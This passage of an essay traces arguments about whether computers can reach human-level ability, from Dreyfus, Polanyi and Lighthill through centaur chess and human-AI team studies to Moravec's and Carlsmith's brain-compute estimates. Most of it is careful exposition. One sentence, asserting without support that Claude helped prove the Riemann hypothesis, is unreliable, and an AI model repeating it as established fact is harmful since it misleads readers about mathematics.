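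Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because a computer needs explicit facts, and nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter in everyday life. He gave the example of a program that bets on horses using each horse's age, jockey and past results. It might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average bettor, but the result can also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. The program would never finish if it checked everything that could matter, so it has to ignore most facts and will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

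Suppose a programmer tries to deal with the goldenrod by writing rules:

1. Bet on the horse with the best recent results.
2. Don't bet on it if it is allergic to goldenrod.
3. Ignore the allergy if no goldenrod is in flower near the track.
4. Don't ignore it if the horse spent the morning in a field full of goldenrod.
5. Ignore it after all if a vet has treated the horse.
6. Don't bet on the horse if the treatment makes horses drowsy.

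The exceptions have their own exceptions, and each one involves another subject, from botany to veterinary medicine. Someone who knows horses can see on race day that a drowsy horse is a bad bet, without thinking about goldenrod.

Dreyfus argued that a second program, added to decide which facts are relevant, would need its own way of telling what is relevant, and so on without end unless a person stepped in. He saw a similar problem in language. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists largely of other words, whose meanings depend in turn on that word. A program that has to settle every meaning exactly therefore cannot begin, whereas people settle each meaning only as far as they need to.

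Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that people mostly don't rely on facts and rules to get by. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes common sense as know-how, meaning that people know what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with water and blocks for several years learns how liquids and solids behave, but probably has no theory of physics. In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned only in a footnote that the body might be essential to intelligence, but he defended that view in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

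The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He also wrote, in a passage that Knowledge Jump quotes, that we can recognize one face among a million but usually can't tell how we do it. An engineer who asks an expert for the rules behind such a skill won't get them, even if the expert is willing to help.

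Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a computer could therefore simulate it in principle. But he thought that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He expected digital computers to do well at simple formal problems, to make only limited progress at chess, and to fail at riddles, real translation and the recognition of distorted patterns. He thought those tasks would require an entirely different kind of machine. In the meantime, he wanted people to use computers as assistants that would look up words for a translator or count out variations for a chess player.

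### Too many possibilities

Even when the rules are exact, a program may face too many possibilities to search. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each player, means examining 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 million billion. A computer that examined a million sequences per second would need 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in about a month, but looking one more move ahead for each player would multiply the number of sequences by 35 × 35 = 1,225, and the search would take over a century. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion, and it is why faster computers alone did little for the early programs.

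It became a main argument of a report that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned to help it decide which AI research to fund. James Lighthill, a famous expert on fluid dynamics, wrote the report. McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field. The council published his report alongside replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill applied the argument to knowledge as well as to moves. He argued that as a program gains facts, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively, so methods that work on small problems fail on large ones.

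Lighthill concluded that general methods were impractical and that programs needed detailed heuristics for each problem. According to *Lighthill report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he considered the attempt to build a robot with common sense and hand-eye coordination entirely disappointing, and expected researchers to abandon such work within 25 years. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

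The arithmetic is right, but it is an argument only against exhaustive search, not against intelligent machines. A chess master faces the same 35 moves and seriously considers only a few, so there must be some way of choosing well. Lighthill had good reason to say that nobody in 1973 knew how to give a general-purpose program that ability. But his forecast was wrong, as Simon's was, since people were still building robots in 1998.

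### Expert systems and Cyc

A program can search less if it has more knowledge to draw on. In 1973 Minsky proposed storing everyday knowledge in "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, and include default assumptions. The program would assume there was a cake unless it had information to the contrary. Defaults handle ordinary exceptions, but the program still has to recognize which frame applies and which assumptions to drop when something unexpected happens.

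Terry Winograd ran into this problem after writing SHRDLU, a program that obeyed English commands about a simulated world of blocks. Researchers had hoped to enlarge such miniature worlds and join them together until they resembled the real world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Winograd lost faith in the project and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

Companies did better by keeping to narrow subjects. An expert system is a program built from if-then rules, which engineers usually collect by questioning specialists. One such system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to figures Muehlhauser quotes, and in 1988 DuPont was using 100 expert systems. These systems were useful assistants, but outside their subjects they lacked facts that are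 obvious to anyone.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out in the 1980s to supply those facts, and after forty years it had accumulated 25 million. The computer scientist Peter Denning and B. Scot Rousse wrote in a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM that even this was not enough common sense to turn expert systems into experts. They are critics of the whole approach, but no other hand-written collection of facts has come close to producing human-level AI either.

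Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that people who try to spell out everyday physics either produce rules that take further common sense to apply or end up with formulas too complicated to be in a child's mind. Minsky had once hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but in 1982 he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, fits the early programs well. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, programs proved theorems in logic with relatively little effort, while researchers needed an immense amount of calculation just to make a machine tell horizontal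 lines from vertical ones.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them elaborate machinery that does both without their noticing. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it. It impresses them because they find it hard, but it may take much less computation than catching a ball.

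This explains why programmers underestimated perception, since nobody has to think about how to see. It is less reliable for predicting what machines will learn next. Language is also recent by evolutionary standards, but computers could recognize objects in photographs years before they could hold a fluent conversation.

### Learning what nobody can write down

Frank Rosenblatt suggested in the 1950s that if intelligent behavior is hard to describe, it is easier to build a network that learns it. His perceptron learned to sort simple patterns. Each of its units switched on if its inputs, multiplied by adjustable weights, added up to more than a threshold.

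In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that perceptrons with one trainable layer have severe limits. To see the kind of problem they found, suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, and should switch on only when exactly one input is on.

- When neither input is on, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- When one input is on, the unit must switch on, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
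- When both are on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights works, but adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would not prove useful, and funding for neural networks largely disappeared. The field revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight in the inner layers affects the error.

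Learning from examples makes Polanyi's observation much less of an obstacle. People can't state the rules for recognizing a friend's face, but they can label photographs of the friend, and training can find weights that let a model recognize the face. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) writes that machine learning enabled AI to "get around" what economists call Polanyi's paradox.

Dreyfus was therefore right that hand-written rules would fail in everyday life, largely for the reasons he gave. Today's language models did not learn to translate or solve riddles from a programmer's list of facts. But he was wrong to say that no digital computer would do these things, because neural networks run on digital computers. He was also wrong to say that there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not.

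The Dreyfus brothers welcomed the revival of neural networks but doubted that a network would generalize as people do. Any set of examples fits more than one rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. People mostly agree on which continuations are reasonable. The brothers thought that a network might not share people's sense of what is reasonable unless it also had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

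Language models are good evidence that a body is not needed, at least for work done in words. They have no body, but have learned a good deal of what people find reasonable from the enormous amount people have written. A model trained on text about hay fever and horse racing can mention the goldenrod even if no programmer thought of it, though it may not do so every time it matters.

### Denning's five kinds of tacit knowledge

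In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2026) denies that machine learning solves the problem. He lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks it cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes the book at length.

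He starts from the fact that a computer can only process what someone or something has encoded in a physical form. He argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding, so computers cannot acquire it, and that larger language models won't change that. His column with Rousse applies this to learning. People are generally unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it, so a machine that draws inferences from what they have written is unlikely to find it.

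Denning's example is a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. But microphones, cameras and pressure sensors can record the playing, and a learning system needs examples of it, not an explanation. In a 2005 abstract that appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, Kurt Fenstermacher argued more generally that people's inability to state what they know doesn't mean nobody can represent it formally. Face recognition is already an example, since software can recognize faces even though people can't explain how they do it.

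Denning himself expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to understand. If they do, digital machines can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. Denning calls this knowledge alien, but what matters for human-level AI is whether it lets machines do the same tasks as well as people do, which has to be tested.

His argument is stronger where records are missing. He and Rousse point out that many people's circumstances prevent them from expressing themselves, so what they know never reaches the texts that models learn from. This could keep AI from matching some abilities in practice, but people can collect more records.

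The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the lasting barrier to AI is the tacit knowledge that people have as members of a society. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), he accepts that science could in principle make bodily skills explicit, but not this social knowledge. Lowney doesn't think self-driving cars prove Collins or Dreyfus wrong. They do show that a machine can drive in traffic, where drivers depend on unwritten conventions as well as the highway code, without growing up among the people who follow them.

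Denning also says that language models manipulate words without understanding them. The best-known argument for such a view is the Chinese room, which Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages, and producing answers as good as a native speaker's without knowing any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the whole system of person, book and room understands Chinese even if the person does not. Whoever is right, Searle assumes that the answers are that good, so his argument cannot show that a computer would fail at any task.

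Bodily skill remains the hardest part of Denning's list for learning machines. Books contain little about how tightly to hold an egg, and a video of someone holding one doesn't show the pressure. In *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, Denning discusses a video of Destin Sandlin trying to ride a bicycle with reversed steering. Sandlin knew exactly what was different about the bicycle, but he still had to practice before he could ride it. A robot can practice too, but practicing is slow and breaks things, which helps explain why robots have lagged behind software. Robots do have one advantage over Sandlin, because once one learns to ride, engineers can copy its weights into every other robot with the same body.

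## People and computers working as teams, 1960 to 2026

Dreyfus wanted computers to assist translators and chess players because he doubted that computers could replace them. Five years earlier the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed a much closer partnership, although he expected machines to overtake people eventually. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. After several hours of converting the figures, he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

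Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed handing clerical work to a computer that would respond fast enough for a person to think with it. In a symbiosis, two different organisms live closely together, as the fig tree does with the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would test hypotheses against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. People would also handle situations that are each too unlikely to program for but together come up too often to ignore.

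Licklider called the partnership between people and computers an interim, conceding "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He had also seen that people could stop being partners while still working in the system. In some large control systems, the operators mainly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and he refused to call that symbiosis.

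The engineer Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, turned the partnership between people and computers into a research program. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. One of his examples was an architect designing a building at a large screen, with a computer as the architect's "clerk". He would have judged the clerk by how much it improved the architect's work, not by how well it could design a building alone.

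### Centaurs

Chess players were among the first to face the question of whether computers would match human ability or remain assistants. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, he tried playing with a computer as his partner.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the first "Advanced Chess" match, which he played against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running a chess program. The programs caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had canceled his advantage in calculation.

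In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Players later called such teams centaurs. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, but the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four chess programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, around a thousand points below some of the grandmasters in the event. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, which for a thousand points is about one point in 317 games. The amateurs won the final 2½–1½. Some onlookers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

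Kasparov attributed the result to a better process, since the amateurs were unusually good at getting their computers to look deeply into a position. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a smaller human role, in which the person mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed.

It is hard to say when human partners stopped improving a chess computer's play. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to grade the moves in eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008, along with a similar number of performances by computers alone from the same years. The human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than their proportional share of the top places when ranked by the size of their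 errors. At a large freestyle event in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third.

People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one position, the programs of the time recommended castling, which would leave White a pawn ahead. Edwards knew the pawn would be useless because Black could set up a blockade and draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate. According to Edwards, chess programs based on neural networks changed everything within about two years.

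The next world final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of its games were draws and that the only ten wins came because one of the players died. Ten people shared the title. In almost three years, no player found an idea that an opponent with a good program could not answer. The draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, since two perfect teams would also draw.

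Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain that human help can become harmful because a person whose moves are worse than the machine's is more likely to spoil its choice than improve it. They also argue that people can find new ways to contribute, and cite evidence that skill at choosing and tuning programs became more valuable as skill at chess became less so. However, programs can take over that job too. A Marginal Revolution post reports that researchers combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero into a system that switched between them when one got stuck, and that it played better than AlphaZero alone.

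A human style of play may still have something to offer in chess. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired a program that imitates human players with a superhuman one, and found that the team could in principle do much better than either program alone if it always followed the right one. But a network trained to choose between them, with no knowledge of chess, chose better than a chess expert.

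### How far chess is a guide

In a 2018 comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the AI writer Gwern Branwen wrote that the era of human-computer teams had lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in the board game Go. Branwen thought people should have expected this, because nothing was going to stop the programs from improving. One reader objected that people can learn little about the whole range of human work from games with limited options and full information. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalize from chess when the lesson was comforting.

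Chess differs from architecture in what a person can tell the computer and in how a program can learn. Everything that matters to the next move is on the board, so a chess player has no private information to give the machine. The rules are fixed and the result is clear, so a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. An architect, by contrast, may know something the computer doesn't, such as that the client's mother is thinking of moving in, and nobody can build a million versions of a house extension to see which one the family likes.

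In chess, an amateur with a home computer could once beat a supercomputer, but twenty years later the amateur would get the best results by letting the computer play alone. This is evidence of what happens once a computer has the same information as the person working with it and makes better decisions, but it is a poor guide to how soon computers will be able to do other work without people.

### When teams do worse than machines

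Ciancarini and Pareschi write the two possible comparisons as formulas. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then Engelbart's comparison is

P(H + A) − P(H),

the improvement over the person alone, which researchers call augmentation. The stricter comparison is

P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)},

the improvement over whichever partner does better alone. If this is positive the team has synergy, and if it is negative one partner should have worked alone.

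Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23). Teams beat both partners when the person was the better one (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Teams also did worse than the better partner at choosing between fixed options. They seemed to do better at creating things such as texts or images, but with only 34 results the gain could have been chance.

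Two tasks with the same experimental design illustrate the pattern. The AI was equally accurate at both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the computer. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also could not judge whether the computer's advice was good.

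Most of these systems came before modern language models, so the result might have been out of date. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find and read the studies, and they checked samples of the agents' work. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Teams did better when person and machine handled different parts of the task, though that may reflect which tasks are easy to divide.

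*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71 percent. People working with the model did better than either alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. The paper then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which the AI gave advice once, with an explanation but no conversation. In that experiment, teams did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

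Conversation probably helps because it lets a person question the answer. People who were better at working out what information the model had got more help from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. But GPT-4o missed only 29 percent of the questions on its own, and stronger models miss far fewer, which leaves their partners less to improve on.

Some simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, and a person checks each answer, correcting a wrong one with probability *c* and spoiling a right one with probability *s*. The team is right with probability

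*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The team's accuracy is greater than *a* only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *s*, which means *c*/*s* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). When the AI is 73 percent accurate, the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects must be at least 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they spoil. The bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes to reach 90 percent. The people judging hotel reviews must have spoiled more than one in twenty of the AI's correct answers.

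Now take a careful checker who corrects half of all mistakes and spoils only 2 percent of correct answers:

| AI alone | With the checker | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 85.0% | +12.0 |
| 95% | 95.6% | +0.6 |
| 99% | 97.5% | −1.5 |

The checker is equally careful in the first and last rows, but by the last row the machine makes fewer mistakes than the checker. In practice the remaining mistakes would probably also be harder to spot. Someone can still help a very accurate machine by stepping in only when they have information it lacks. If the architect hears about the client's mother on the phone, correcting the drawings is unlikely to spoil them. People help a team as long as they can catch the machine's errors or supply missing information, and in chess they can no longer do either.

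### Doctors

Diagnosis depends on both. In October 2026 the journal Science published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check each other's reasoning. Working through simulated cases, it asked questions and ordered tests one step at a time. The hardest were 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The Korean news report 박 (2026), in *“의사보다 낫네”…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the percentages of correct diagnoses:

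| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with textbooks and internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 83 | 22 | 36 |
| Emergency department | 80 | 47 (references not specified) | |

The emergency cases matter more for ordinary medicine, because journals publish cases that are unusual. The system did much better than the doctors on both sets, but the comparison favored it because, as the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, the doctors were generalists. A hospital would give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The study also provides little evidence about treatment, since, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

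In a simulation, someone has already written down what the patient would say and what each test would show. A doctor at the bedside has to notice that the patient is playing down the pain, or that the pills in the bag don't match the prescription. Doctors could still supply missing information of this kind, but they seem less likely to help by catching the system's errors. To improve on a system that is right 83 percent of the time, a doctor would have to correct a share of its wrong diagnoses nearly five times as large as the share of right ones they overrule. That may be difficult for generalists who solve a third of these cases themselves.

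Radiology has shown that AI can be highly accurate on a test without making doctors redundant. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and that they were using AI to sharpen images, take measurements and flag possible abnormalities. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

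Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise on which scan to order, compare the result with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors, and the law generally requires a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Faster reading can also make scans cheaper and so increase demand for them. Hinton's forecast failed because he predicted the future of a whole occupation from one task. Its failure is weaker evidence about whether a machine could eventually do the other tasks as well.

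### Programmers and scientists

People are not very good at telling whether AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

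METR thought one likely reason was that the programmers had years of unwritten knowledge about how their own projects fitted together, which the AI lacked. The programmers also spent time checking and repairing AI code that did not fit. In early 2025, the AI assistant took more of these programmers' attention than it saved on those projects.

Unlike the first trial, METR's follow-up suggested that AI saved programmers time. In February 2026 METR estimated that programmers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have had to do without it. The trial was therefore most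 likely to be missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

Scientists report larger savings. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. METR's first trial gives reason not to take the seven hours literally. The answers about hypotheses are more informative. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up one stage of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

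Licklider wanted the computer to plot the graphs so that he could have the ideas. Some researchers still work in partnership with computers, but they now divide the work differently. The computer helps them produce more ideas than they can test, and they spend their time in the laboratory finding out which are true.

When AI helps make a discovery, it can be hard to establish how much people contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had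 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

This dispute depends on who worked out which databases to search and what an interesting enzyme would look like, not on how many agents ran or for how long. If someone at Anthropic told the agents, that person supplied the information that made the search feasible, and the agents did what Licklider wanted from a computer, only much faster. If the agents worked it out themselves, they did the part he had reserved for people. Levent Alpöge was more explicit about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, describing a collaboration in which the human guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

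## Whether enough computing power brings human-level ability, 1988 to 2026

Licklider could not say whether the partnership between people and computers would last 10 years or 500. In 1988 Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, tried to calculate when computers could match people. He assumed that a machine needs about as much computing power as a brain to do what a brain does. Computers were getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so he could work out when that much power would become affordable. But first he had to estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second.

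### The brain in operations per second

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million patches of an image, about ten times a second. Moravec (1998) reasoned as follows:

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
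2. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of nerve cells instead of by volume, which gave 10¹³ calculations per second. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he again predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He was about right. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. The third step of his estimate is the weak one, because nobody knows whether the rest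 of the brain does as much work per cubic centimeter as the retina.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is probably too high as a count of signals, since most nerve cells fire much less often than 200 times per second.

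The most thorough estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which was a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One of them counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
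| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Operations per second (the product) | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An arithmetic operation on an ordinary computer erases several bits, so the limit is lower when counted in operations. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

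Some estimates are far higher. The physicist Jack Tuszynski and colleagues estimate that the brain might perform around 10²⁸ operations per second if it computes inside its microtubules, as Penrose suggested. That is over a million times the number of bits the brain has enough energy to erase each second, so almost none of those operations could erase a bit. A quantum computer can operate without erasing bits, but there is no good evidence that the brain works this way.

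Supercomputers reached most of these figures years ago:

| Estimate | Operations per second | First computer to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by nerve cells | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| Moravec, by volume | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | AI clusters, by about 2026 |

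A single Ironwood, an AI chip that Google introduced in 2025, performs up to 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, between four and five times Carlsmith's middle figure for a human brain. A cluster of 600,000 of them, a plausible size for a large training system in 2026, could reach 2.8 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to more than two million brains. These chips work with less precise numbers than the older supercomputers did, and in practice they run at perhaps 40 percent of their top speed, but neither point matters much at that scale.

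Roadrunner could not hold a conversation or recognize a cat. So either the estimates were too low, or computing power is not enough without the right software. The second explanation is more likely, because every estimate assumed a program that made good use of the hardware, and nobody had one in 2008. Learning does not by itself bring human-level ability either. A person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ per second. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times as many, and it still could not do an architect's job. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the person's brain.

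Hardware still mattered a great deal because more computing power made better software possible, although researchers had to find that software. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes how AI and robotics researchers were stuck for years with computers that performed a million instructions per second. By the mid-1990s they had workstations a hundred times faster, and their robots began to drive long distances. Backpropagation had been around since the 1980s but had its greatest successes only after researchers could run it on fast graphics chips.

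### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought that finding it would take much longer than Kurzweil expected. In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, they argued against his forecast that machines would far surpass people by 2045:

1. Faster hardware is useless for this purpose without software as capable as a human mind.
2. To write that software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of how the mind works.
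3. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.
4. Understanding of the mind will therefore not grow exponentially, even if computing power does.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it would fit in about 50 million bytes when compressed. He also denied that software improves slowly. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000.

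The planning problem is a special case, and the size of the genome doesn't show how easy the brain is to understand. But the second step of Allen and Greaves's argument turned out to be wrong. Developers trained language models without a detailed theory of the mind, much as Turing had suggested, and still understand only part of what happens inside them.

The brake may still apply to research on training methods. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If better training methods also become harder to find, AI companies will need ever more research effort to keep up their pace. AI could do some of that research, a possibility neither side discussed in much detail in 2011.

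In 2002, Kurzweil had already bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor doubted that a machine without a human body and human experience could do it. The loser pays $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each interview. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

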